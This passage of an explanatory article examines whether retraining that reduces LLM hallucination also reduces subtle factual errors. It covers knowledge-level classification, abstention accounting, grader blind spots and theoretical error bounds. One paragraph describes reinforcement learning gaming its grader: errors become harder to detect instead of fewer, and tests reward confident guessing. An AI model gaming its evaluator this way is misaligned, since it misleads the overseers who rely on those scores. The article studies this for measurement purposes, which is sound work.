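# Does retraining that reduces AI hallucination also reduce subtle factual errors?

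## Subtle factual errors and the edge of a model's knowledge

A hallucination is a false statement that a large language model presents as fact. A gross hallucination, such as an invented person, court case or scientific paper, is a fabrication. A subtle factual error is a wrong detail in an otherwise correct statement about something real. For example, when a user asks for a biography of a little-known footballer, a model may invent the player and his career, or it may describe a real player and name the right club but give the wrong year for his transfer.

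Developers retrain models in several ways to reduce hallucination. If a retrained model makes fewer false statements overall, the whole reduction may come from fewer fabrications. We need separate evidence to tell whether the model also makes fewer subtle errors and fewer errors about facts it has only partly learned.

### How a model produces a fact

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and contains no list of footballers. Developers first set the parameters by pre-training, in which they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. The result is the base model. When it has no search engine or document to consult, whatever it can state about a footballer comes from how this text changed the parameters.

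To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. After the words "he joined the club in", the model will produce a year, because years follow such words in the training text, even if its parameters don't favour the right year. Cossio (2025) notes in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* that factual accuracy is not the direct goal of this process.

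Some evidence suggests that language models store new facts mainly in their feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on facts that were new to it. The model learned about 94% of those facts when the researchers adjusted only the feed-forward layers, but about 1% when they adjusted only the attention layers, which carry information from one word to another.

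### What retraining changes

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example responses. A biography among the examples teaches the model the form and tone of a biography, but it also makes the model more likely to state the specific year the biography gives. If the base model had not learned that year, the example trains it to state something it had no basis for. Researchers had long suspected that this encourages hallucination, and Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in a controlled experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

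In preference tuning, a person or another model judges which of two responses to the same request is better, and training makes that response more probable relative to the other. This can correct the transfer year only if the two responses give different years and the judge noticed the difference.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from checking each claim against a reference text. When it comes from human preferences, RL overlaps with preference training. In principle, RL can make the model more reliable about a year it gets right only some of the time, because responses with the right year score higher. If no response contains the right year, the procedure can only reward leaving the year out.

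Data curation changes the training examples but not the training method. Developers can remove examples that state facts outside the base model's knowledge, or rewrite them to state only facts within it. The result is knowledge-aligned data. None of these methods gives the model access to outside sources when it generates an answer.

### The error and the fact

Classifications of hallucination usually distinguish in some way between wrong details and inventions. Cossio puts "incorrect facts" and "fabricated entities" under separate headings. The first heading includes the claim by Google's chatbot Bard that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first images of an exoplanet (a planet outside the solar system). The telescope, planets and images are all real, but earlier images existed, so only "first" is wrong. The same heading also includes the statement that Thomas Edison invented the internet,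 which is not a subtle error, so "incorrect facts" is a broader category than subtle factual errors.

Other researchers define hallucination more narrowly or more widely. Kaplan and colleagues define it as an incorrect answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, and Gekhman and colleagues use nearly the same definition in their experiment. Under this definition, a model that makes up a career for a player it never had any information about is not hallucinating, though it is in the ordinary sense. Many researchers also apply the word to a summary that contradicts its source document. This is a faithfulness hallucination, and it can occur however much the model knows about the world.

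Papers on this topic often conflate the subtlety of an error with how close a fact is to the edge of a model's knowledge. An error is subtle when the false part is small beside the true part, while a fact is near the edge when the model doesn't reliably get it right. A subtle error need not involve a fact near the edge. Cossio gives the example of a model that puts the speed of light at 100,000 km/s, a wrong figure in an otherwise sound statement about one of the best-documented constants in physics. Conversely, an error about a half-known fact can be a fabrication, as when a model knows little more than the footballer's name and nationality and fills the gap with a club that never existed.

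Most tests of factual knowledge mark short answers right or wrong, regardless of how far off they are. If the player moved in 1986, "1987" and "1934" both score zero, and so would the name of an imaginary club if the question asked where he went. Sorting the results by how well the model knew each fact beforehand therefore gives information about the edge of its knowledge, but not about the size of its errors.

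### The knowledge boundary and the four SLiCK levels

Gekhman and colleagues use "know" in a minimal sense, counting a model as knowing the answer to a question if it generates that answer when prompted. But a model may get a fact right under some phrasings or samples and wrong under others. The facts for which this happens make up its knowledge boundary.

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, defines this range formally. It represents a piece of knowledge as a set of question-and-answer pairs that all express it. A pair passes if the model gives the correct answer *a* to the question *q* a probability above a threshold, P(*a*|*q*) > ε. If every tested phrasing passes, the knowledge is prompt-agnostic. If some phrasing passes but at least one tested phrasing fails, it is prompt-sensitive, the class that comes closest to the half-known facts. If no phrasing passes,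 the knowledge is unknown to the model. An earlier formulation, in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024), sets ε above 0.5, so that the right answer has to be more probable than all the wrong ones together. In both papers, the boundary encloses everything the model can answer under at least one phrasing, so prompt-sensitive facts fall just inside it.

Nobody can try every phrasing of a question, so experiments need a finite procedure. The most influential is SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which Gekhman and colleagues devised for their fine-tuning experiment. It keeps the question fixed and varies the examples that precede it. The researchers build ten prompts, each containing four randomly drawn solved questions of the same type, followed by the question under test. For each prompt they record one greedy answer, in which the model takes the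 most probable word at every step (temperature 0), and 16 sampled answers, in which it draws words at random, favouring the likelier ones (temperature 0.5). The level depends on how many of the resulting 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers match the correct answer.

| Level | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Question and correct answer | Answers from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | play no part | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes | Ernest Holmes every time |
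| MaybeKnown | some correct, some wrong | play no part | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda | Belmopan under some prompts, Punta Gorda under others |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist | greedy: film director, actor; sampled: musician, journalist |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas |

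The wrong answer in the MaybeKnown row is a near miss, since Toledo District is in Belize, whose capital is Belmopan. The answers about Benedict are spread over four American states. Two examples don't prove a general pattern, but they show how a half-known fact can lead to an error that looks right.

A fact's level depends on the model, and these figures are for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. On a large set of questions about people, places and works, 24% of the facts were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown, so two in five lay in the middle levels. The shares vary greatly with the type of question. For "Which country is it located in?", Gekhman and colleagues classed about 56% of the facts as HighlyKnown and 5% as Unknown. For "Where was this person born?", about 5% were HighlyKnown and 53% Unknown, with the remaining 43% in between. Most biographical details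 like those in the footballer's life story are therefore likely to be in the middle levels or Unknown, at least for this model.

SLiCK is an imperfect measure of what a model knows. A single correct answer among 160 samples moves a question from Unknown to WeaklyKnown, and when there are few plausible answers, the model could guess correctly by chance. The scoring also requires an exact match with the reference answer. When the researchers inspected 100 answers that had failed this test, 90 were wrong, and the other ten were paraphrases or were more or less specific than the reference, so SLiCK probably places some facts a level too low. "Unknown" means only that the right answer never appeared in 170 attempts. The fact may be missing from the model's parameters, or the model may encode it but fail to recall it with these prompts.

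### Two ways for an error to disappear

Suppose a model writes a biography with the wrong transfer year, and the wrong year is gone after retraining. The new biography may give the right year, or it may give no year because the model now abstains, either by omitting the year or by outputting "I don't know". Abstention is easy to overlook in a long text because the biography only becomes a little shorter and vaguer.

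Distinguishing these outcomes requires two measures. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and the error rate is the share of its answers that are wrong. Gekhman and colleagues lowered both by training a model to say "I don't know." They fine-tuned two copies of the model on the same questions, half of which were Unknown. The first copy's training data gave the correct answer to every question, while the second's gave "I don't know" for the Unknown half. In the test, the first copy answered every question and got 43.0% right, an error rate of 57.0%. The second answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, an error rate of 38.2%.

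Out of 1,000 questions, the first copy answers 430 correctly and 570 incorrectly. The second answers about 363 correctly and 224 incorrectly, and declines the other 413. The second copy misleads its user far less often, which is useful, but it also gives fewer correct answers, so its lower error rate is not evidence that it has become better at recalling what it half knows. A report needs to include both the error rate among answers and the number of correct answers to show the benefit and the loss.

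### What readers miss

The main reason to treat subtle errors separately is that people are bad at detecting them. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 participants answers to general-knowledge questions in three versions: correct, with a minor hallucination, and with a major one. In one set, the correct answer gave the colour as white. The minor version changed it to a "pale violet hue", and the major version to a brilliant neon green that space agencies kept secret. Participants rated accuracy on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted either of the two lowest ratings as a detection. Participants detected 52.94% of the major hallucinations and 28.56% of the minor ones. Random ratings would have detected 40%. A warning that the answers might contain inaccuracies raised detection of the minor errors only from 25.28% to 31.76%.

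The researchers had GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, write these errors deliberately. A violet tint where one expects white looks odd, so a naturally occurring wrong date, such as 1987 instead of 1986, may well be harder to catch. A later experiment, *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), again found that readers rated minor hallucinations as more accurate than major ones, and that they were less sure of their judgement on the minor ones. Readers strongly inclined to think things through did better than others only on the major errors, so effort does not seem to make up for missing knowledge. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside the laboratory, where students notice obvious errors in familiar subjects but miss subtle ones in complex or unfamiliar fields, the fields where they have most reason to ask for help.

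People's difficulty in detecting subtle errors can also affect retraining. Participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues could press "like" or "dislike" buttons modelled on those in ChatGPT, whose operator uses such reactions to improve the model. They liked 52% and disliked 28% of the answers with minor hallucinations, and liked 34% and disliked 48% of those with major ones. Preference tuning on judgements like these would discourage fabrications much more strongly than subtle errors such as a wrong year.

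## What results would show that a fix transfers, or that it does not

Two retrained models can reduce total errors by the same amount and still differ greatly on the facts they half know. In an invented example, researchers sort 1,000 test questions into the four SLiCK levels by repeatedly questioning the original model. That model answers every question and gets 413 wrong. The researchers then retrain two copies of it by different methods, producing models X and Y.

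| Level before retraining | Questions | Errors, original | Errors, X | Errors, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 450 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| MaybeKnown | 180 | 60 | 58 | 35 |
| WeaklyKnown | 120 | 105 | 100 | 50 |
| Unknown | 250 | 240 | 40 | 115 |
| Total | 1,000 | 413 | 206 | 206 |

Both models make 206 errors, a reduction of 50%, so a developer who published only the total would report the same success for both. But 200 of the 207 errors that X no longer makes were on Unknown questions. On the MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown questions together, X's errors fall from 165 to 158 (4%), while Y's fall from 165 to 85 (48%).

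### Where the errors went

These counts don't show whether Y's 80 missing errors on half-known facts became correct answers or abstentions, or whether Y also stopped giving some answers that were right. Three quite different versions of Y all make 85 errors on the 300 half-known questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 135 | 165 | 0 | 100% | 55.0% |
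| Y, if it corrects answers | 215 | 85 | 0 | 100% | 28.3% |
| Y, if it declines only where it would be wrong | 135 | 85 | 80 | 73.3% | 38.6% |
| Y, if it declines at random | 70 | 85 | 145 | 51.7% | 54.8% |

Only the version that corrects answers has become better at recalling half-known facts. The version that declines selectively gives as many correct answers as the original and withholds 80 wrong ones, which helps its users. The version that declines at random has not improved. It withholds almost half its answers whether they are right or wrong, so about 55% of the answers it gives are still wrong. Its developer could nevertheless truthfully claim 48% fewer errors on half-known facts.

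Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, write the accounting as an equation. In words, it is:

errors after = errors before − (corrected − broken) − withheld errors

"Corrected" is the number of questions the model used to get wrong and now gets right, and "broken" is the number it used to get right and now gets wrong. For the selective version of Y, the equation gives 165 − (0 − 0) − 80 = 85. Researchers have to compare the two models' answers question by question to calculate the terms, because corrected and broken answers can cancel out in the totals.

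*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), by Amatya, Setty and colleagues, applied five factuality training methods to the same Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the last training stage of one of them, FactGRPO, corrected 38 wrong answers and made 42 correct ones wrong.

In the same experiment, some errors did become abstentions. On 1,000 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test, the original model declined to answer 812, got 34 right and got 154 wrong. After training with FLAME, it declined 851, got 32 right and got 117 wrong. Wrong answers fell by 24%, and accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, although the number of correct answers did not rise.

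### Comparing models at equal coverage

If a model answers *A* out of *N* questions, its coverage is *c* = *A*/*N*, and its risk, the error rate among its answers, is *r* = (wrong answers)/*A*. Coverage and risk together are not enough to determine which of two models is better at abstaining.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Of all questions, the first model answers 0.05% incorrectly and 4.95% correctly, while the second answers 8% incorrectly and 72% correctly. These figures don't show which model is better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

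To find out, researchers draw a risk–coverage curve. They have the model answer every question and give each answer a confidence score, for example from the probability of its words or from how well several sampled answers agree. They then discard the answers that score below a threshold and calculate the coverage and error rate of the rest. Repeating this for every threshold produces a curve that runs from a few very confident answers to all of them. A lower curve is better, and the area under it, ∫₀¹ *r*(*c*) d*c*, summarizes it in one number. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also gives the error rate at fixed coverages of 80% and 90%. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between misclassifying an item and rejecting it.

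A model trained to abstain has a single point instead of such a curve, because training fixes how often it answers. Researchers can still compare it with the original model by drawing the original's curve and reading off the error rate at the retrained model's coverage. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) calls this kind of comparison "the only fair way" to judge a rule that sets its own coverage.

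The version of Y that declines selectively has an error rate of 38.6% at a coverage of 73.3%. To compare the original model at the same coverage, the researchers discard its 80 least confident answers to the half-known questions. If 60 of those were wrong, 105 of the remaining 220 answers are wrong, an error rate of 47.7%, and retraining has lowered the rate by nine points. If all 80 were wrong, the original model's error rate is also 38.6%, and a confidence threshold would have achieved the same error rate without retraining.

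Zhang and colleagues split the error rate at a given coverage into its sources:

*r*(*c*) = *r*₀/*c* − *G*ans − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *G*dis

*r*₀ is the error rate of the original model when it answers everything. *G*ans is the number of corrected answers minus the number of broken ones, divided by the number of questions the retrained model answers. *G*dis is the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong. For the version of Y that corrects answers, coverage is 1 and *G*ans is 80/300, so the error rate is 0.55 − 0.267 = 0.283. For the selective version, *G*ans is 0 and *G*dis is 1, so the error rate is 0.75 − 0.364 = 0.386. For the random version, *G*dis is only 0.552, almost the same as the original model's error rate of 0.55.

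The result of comparing training with a confidence threshold depends on how good the confidence score is. Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model both to answer and to abstain, on three models and three sets of questions. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model got an average of 84.29% wrong. Applying a threshold to the original model reached only 59.47% with a simple confidence score based on word probabilities, but 84.64% with semantic entropy, which measures how far sampled answers differ in meaning. Comparing TruthRL with the simple score alone would therefore have made training seem necessary for choosing which questions to decline. TruthRL's remaining advantage was a net gain in correct answers, equal to about 5% of the questions it answered.

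For half-known facts, researchers also need to match coverage within the middle levels. Model X may have 80% coverage because it declines 200 Unknown questions and no others. At the same overall coverage, a thresholded original model would also decline some half-known questions, so the comparison would mix Unknown and half-known questions.

### Criteria for the two claims

The criteria are different for half-known facts and for subtle errors.

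| Claim | Results that confirm it | Results that refute it | Results that decide nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to half-known facts | More correct answers to MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown questions, and a lower error rate at equal coverage than the original model and a control model | On these questions, the error rate at equal coverage stays close to the control model's, while errors on Unknown questions fall | Fewer errors in total, without levels; fewer errors on the middle levels, without coverage |
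| Transfer to subtle errors | A smaller share of wrong details in statements about real things, with at least as many correct details as before | Fabrications fall, but the share of wrong details does not | Fewer false claims in total; fewer wrong details in a shorter or vaguer text; counts from a grader that may overlook small errors |

A model may also have a lower error rate on half-known questions at equal coverage without giving more correct answers. This is a real but more limited kind of transfer, because the model has become better at declining to answer these questions but no better at recalling the answers.

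Showing that a fix does not transfer requires enough questions to rule out a worthwhile effect. Suppose model X answers all 300 half-known questions and makes seven fewer errors, with 30 answers corrected and 23 broken. Chance alone would make the difference vary by about 14 in either direction (1.96 × √53), so the true effect could lie anywhere between seven more errors and 21 fewer. Even 21 fewer would be a reduction of only 13%, which is good evidence against a reduction anywhere near the 50% that X achieved overall. With 30 questions and the same proportions, the range would be more than three times as wide relative to the number of errors, too wide to rule out a worthwhile reduction.

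Y's 48% is not direct evidence about subtle errors, because marking answers right or wrong doesn't separate near misses from inventions. To test whether a fix transfers to subtle errors, researchers need longer texts, such as biographies, in which someone has classified each false statement as a fabrication or a wrong detail. They should also track individual errors. If a model used to invent a footballer's club and now names the right club but the wrong transfer year, it makes one fewer fabrication and one more subtle error. Counting only subtle errors would make the model look worse even though its answer has improved.

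### Levels that shift without any retraining

Researchers have to assign each question's level before retraining and keep it afterward. Suppose retraining makes a model fully reliable on 80 of the 180 MaybeKnown questions, and it gets 55 of the other 100 wrong. Errors on the original group have fallen from 60 to 55. But if the researchers measure the levels again, the 80 questions move up to HighlyKnown, and the error rate for the MaybeKnown group rises from 33% to 55%. The model seems to have got worse at half-known facts because the easiest ones have left the group.

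Fixed levels bring a different problem, because they come from a limited number of attempts. Suppose the original model's greedy answer to a question is right under 10% of all possible prompts. The chance that it fails under all ten of SLiCK's prompts is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, which would put the question in WeaklyKnown or Unknown. Even if retraining changes nothing, the model will still get the question right 10% of the time on a later test, which looks like progress from zero. Similarly, a question that the model gets right under 90% of prompts has a 35% chance of passing all ten and counting as HighlyKnown, so later errors on it look like forgetting.

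This is regression to the mean, in which groups selected for extreme results move back towards the average when tested again. Errors on the lower levels will tend to fall and errors on HighlyKnown questions will tend to rise, even if the model hasn't changed. The effect is stronger with fewer attempts. With three prompts instead of ten, the question with a 10% success rate has a 73% chance of failing every time.

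A control model can separate this drift from the effect of the fix. Testing the original model a second time measures the drift alone. A better control is another copy given the same amount of training without the part meant to reduce hallucination, because any further training may, for instance, teach the model the test's answer format. If the control's errors on half-known questions fall from 165 to 150, Y's 85 errors are 43% fewer than the control's, and X's 158 are more than the control's.

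Amatya and colleagues used this kind of control by testing each method after its supervised fine-tuning stage, before the preference tuning or reinforcement learning that followed. The later stage changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 percentage points. One method, FAITH, scored about 25 points lower on TruthfulQA than the untrained model, so nearly all of that loss came from the supervised stage and not from reinforcement learning, which a test of only the final model could not have shown.

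### Test questions in the training data

Y could also have learned the answers during retraining. If the retraining data include the test questions, or state the same facts in other words, more correct answers show only that Y memorised what it was taught. Removing identical questions is not enough, because "Who founded Science of Mind?" in training gives away the answer to "Which movement did Ernest Holmes found?" in the test. Researchers need to search the training data for the facts themselves and test Y on a set of half-known facts that appear nowhere in it.

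Questions about facts that the developers deliberately trained on can't test transfer either, even if the wording is new, because improvement on them is a direct effect of the retraining. Overlap with the pre-training data distorts the comparison less, since the original model saw the same text and its results already reflect it.

### Graders and small alterations

Checking a short answer against a reference is fairly easy, since 1987 doesn't match 1986. Subtle errors are harder to grade because a person or program has to find a wrong year within a long, mostly accurate text. Automatic graders commonly either ask a language model for an overall judgement or split the text into individual claims and check each against evidence. Cossio lists insensitivity to subtle hallucinations among the known limitations of these automatic metrics, and several recent experiments have tested how serious this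 limitation is.

Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, trained a small model to check summaries against their source while another model is still writing them. They found that an early version often missed subtle hallucinations, including slight changes to factual details and claims that the source suggested but did not support. One summary stated that three women faced charges of trying to join ISIS. In the source, police had arrested three women on terror charges, but only one for trying to join ISIS.

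The researchers then had a GPT-4 model write summaries with small planted errors, such as a parliament of 170 members instead of 120, and added these to the training data. The checker's F1 score, which combines the share of errors it finds with the share of its alarms that are justified, rose from 44.7 to 47.6 on a set of naturally occurring errors and from 77.5 to 78.1 on a set of small edits. The finished version caught a summary that described a man as a US Army veteran although the army had ended his enlistment before basic training, an error that MiniCheck, a well-established checker of similar size, missed. The researchers examined 30 unsupported passages that the finished version still accepted, and attributed 16 to misjudgement of clear input and ten to reliance on surface wording. This analysis identifies a weakness but gives no miss rate, and it concerns faithfulness to a source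 document, not truth about the world.

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), by Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, tested graders on answers with increasing numbers of errors. The researchers took 100 reference answers and produced five versions of each, from a faithful paraphrase to one with most of its facts altered. For example, the mildest alteration to an answer about American independence changed the date from 4 July 1776 to 5 August 1776. A perfect grader's scores would fall steadily as the degree of alteration increased, giving a correlation of −1. The correlations were −0.62 to −0.74 for six language models acting as judges, and −0.82 to −0.87 for pipelines that check answers claim by claim.

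Claim-by-claim checking therefore tracked the amount of error better, at least compared with these judges, which were mostly small models from 2025 or earlier. But a grader's scores can correlate strongly with the amount of error even if it misses the smallest error. A grader that scores the five versions 1, 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 misses the changed date and still has a correlation of −0.97. Gharsallah and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Doddapaneni and colleagues, in which judges missed more than half of the planted drops in quality.

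Newer models also miss many small errors when they have to rely on memory. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) altered names, dates, numbers and other details in Japanese newspaper articles and asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to mark the wrong words without consulting any source. It found 38.8% of the wrong words, and 78.7% of the words it marked were wrong. The model's F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 52.0% on these artificial errors but 16.9% on 147 errors that the newspaper had itself corrected.

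GPT-5.4 was best at detecting errors that clashed with the surrounding text and much worse at detecting those that required knowledge of the world. It was relatively good at spotting wrong units and misplaced digits, probably because these put a figure far from its correct value. A judge without reference material is limited by its own knowledge, and it may well be unreliable on the same dates as the retrained model.

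Access to the source helps models find errors, but not reliably. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), GPT-5.4 checked whether legal citations supported the text that relied on them. With high reasoning effort, it found 59.8% of the errors in one dataset and 82.0% in another, and wrongly flagged 13% to 14% of the sound citations. When it failed to detect that a cited page did not support the point, its answer about two-thirds of the time was that the page expressly contained supporting text. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on scientific manuscripts with verified errors. Under an ordinary reviewing prompt, they caught between 1% and 36% of the numerical contradictions, depending on the model and whether it also received the figures. Prompting for verification raised the overall detection rate across error types from 12.1% to 22.2%.

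Graders can also reject claims that are correct. In *AtomCite* (2026), which tests citations in multi-page documents, one checker caught more than 99% of the errors but also rejected nearly half of the properly supported claims. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims that the grader VeriScore had checked against web search results. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

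That is evidence against the view that graders always overlook errors, although the sample did not separate small errors from large ones. It also suggests another way a score can rise without the model improving. If a grader rejects true but poorly documented details, a model that leaves them out of its biographies will seem more accurate.

Missed errors distort a comparison most when the grader misses one kind far more often than another. Suppose a set of texts contains 100 fabrications and 100 subtle errors, and a grader catches 95% of the fabrications but only 40% of the subtle errors. Retraining removes 80 fabrications and no subtle errors. The true total falls 40%, from 200 to 120, but the grader's count falls 56%, from 135 to 59. Counting the subtle errors separately would correctly show no change, with 40 detected both before and after retraining.

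Even a separate count of subtle errors can mislead if retraining changes which subtle errors the model makes. Reinforcement learning can cause such a change when a grader provides the score, because it penalises only the errors that the grader detects. Suppose a model makes 100 subtle errors both before and after retraining, but the share detected drops from 40% to 25%. The measured count then falls by 38%, even though the model makes as many errors as before. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues used one model to judge answers during training and a different one for the test, but two graders may miss the same errors.

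A more direct check is to plant the same number of small errors in texts from the original and retrained models, then count how many the grader finds in each set. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, as the newspaper corrections suggest, so people should also check every detail in a sample of the texts against reliable sources. Readers without sources miss most subtle errors.

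## What the theory predicts for rarely stated facts

A model can learn to spell from almost any large body of text because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call a fact like a birthday arbitrary because nothing else in the training text reveals it. They proved that a base model that matches the statistics of its training text must make false statements about arbitrary facts missing from that text, at a rate researchers can estimate from the text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to questions and "I don't know" answers. They also argued that the usual tests of language models reward guessing.

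A wrong birthday in an otherwise correct biography is a subtle factual error, so the theory applies to at least some subtle errors.

### From generating statements to judging them

The 2025 proof connects generating valid statements to judging whether a given statement is valid. It uses the language model itself as the judge and shows that every mistake in judging implies mistakes in generating.

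Let E be the set of plausible but false statements. Half the statements in the judging test come from the same source as the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. The other half are picked at random from E. The model accepts a statement as valid if its probability of generating that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E, and otherwise rejects it.

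One of the two kinds of mistake the judge can make is accepting a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates each accepted one with probability above 1/|E|. Each accepted falsehood therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the judging error.

If the judge rejects valid statements, suppose these make up 30% of the source text, and so 15% of the test. A model that matches the source also produces about 30% of its output from statements below the threshold. At most |V| of those statements are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they account for no more than |V|/|E| of the output. The rest of the 30% must be false. Adding the two cases gives

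generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the source text above it. Pre-training tends to keep δ small because, if the model generated statements above the threshold too often or too rarely overall, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions of the text. Training pushes the model towards any such improvement.

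Suppose a user asks for a birthday that the training text never mentions. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date when used as a judge. It is right about the false dates but wrong about the true one, so its judging error is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0, and the generation error must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is almost exactly the same rate.

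### Facts stated exactly once

To apply this to birthdays in general, researchers need to know how often a birthday that comes up is missing from the training text. They can't count missing facts directly, so Kalai and Vempala use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that birthday. Removing one statement at random then has a 20% chance of leaving the text without that birthday. The next statement from the same source is in almost the same position as the removed one, so it has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the training text lacks. A calibrated base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, weighting each birthday by how often it comes up.

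In the 2025 version, the full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

*N* is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of birthdays are seen once and δ is 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only 7.7% for a million examples, but 18.0% for 100 million.

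The 2023 bound has larger corrections. At the same 99% confidence, it subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 0.82, so the bound guarantees nothing in this example. It suits facts with far more false alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where and when.

The bound also depends on assumptions about facts missing from the training text. If researchers assume only that every unseen claim is equally likely to be true, the correction grows with the training set. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the bound then becomes vacuous for large training sets. Kalai and Vempala remove the dependence on training set size by also assuming that all unseen claims have the same expected frequency. They acknowledge that such assumptions may fail for facts that partly follow a pattern.

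Hardly any fact may appear only once in a training set that covers much of the web. Kalai and Vempala answer this objection by noting that developers remove duplicate documents, and that in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows. They mention the minutes of public meetings as a likely source of such facts. They didn't count facts in a real training set, so their argument relies on an analogy with other kinds of data.

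The share of facts seen once is an estimate of how many facts the model has never seen. The model won't necessarily fail on the facts it saw once. To show that the bound can't be much higher, Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorises every answer in its training data, including those it saw once, and guesses at random when it gives an answer it hasn't seen. Its error rate is close to the share seen once, but all its errors concern facts missing from the data.

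### Half-known facts and other limits of the bound

The idealised learner has either memorised an answer or never seen it, so it has no half-known facts. Its unseen facts correspond roughly to the Unknown level in SLiCK. Facts at the MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown levels have probably left some trace in the model's parameters, and the estimate from once-seen facts doesn't explain why the model gets them wrong.

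Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a base model to make errors about facts that appear several times in the training text. They suggest that a model may still get such facts wrong because its parameters have to encode so much other information. The 2025 paper allows for this with a second bound, which replaces the judging error with the lowest that any setting of the model's parameters could achieve. In its letter-counting example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and found one.

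If errors on half-known facts come from limits like these, better training could in principle turn some of them into correct answers. The theory therefore allows that retraining against hallucination may also reduce these errors, but does not predict it. For arbitrary facts that the training text never stated, a model without outside sources can only abstain or guess.

The theory also suggests that some fabrications are easier to remove than some subtle errors. Books and articles usually appear many times in the training text, in catalogues and reference lists, so there is no statistical reason for a base model to invent titles. Kalai and Vempala think changes to pre-training might be enough to correct invented references, but not errors about facts that are often stated only once. However, the bound counts all errors equally, so a biography with one wrong date counts as one error, and so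 does a biography of an invented person. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification.

They also reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable, which they attribute to Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) among others. A program that answers from a fixed table and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", never hallucinates. The bound does not constrain it because its δ is large. In the 2025 proof, "I don't know" is a valid answer, but a calibrated base model gives it only about as often as it appears in the model's source text. A retrained model can abstain far more often, so the bound sets no minimum for its error rate.

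A loss of calibration alone does not show that retraining has reduced errors. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala present this as a trade-off for reducing hallucination. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) argued that post-training (all the training after pre-training) destroys calibration by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error, which encourages confident guessing. The two accounts are compatible because a model can lose calibration either by abstaining more or by guessing more confidently.

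The proof also doesn't cover false statements in the training text. Models repeat some of them, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher than the bound. They note that post-training already reduces some of these repeated errors, such as common misconceptions. If every false statement were removed from the training text, models would still make errors about birthdays missing from that text.

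### When guessing stops paying

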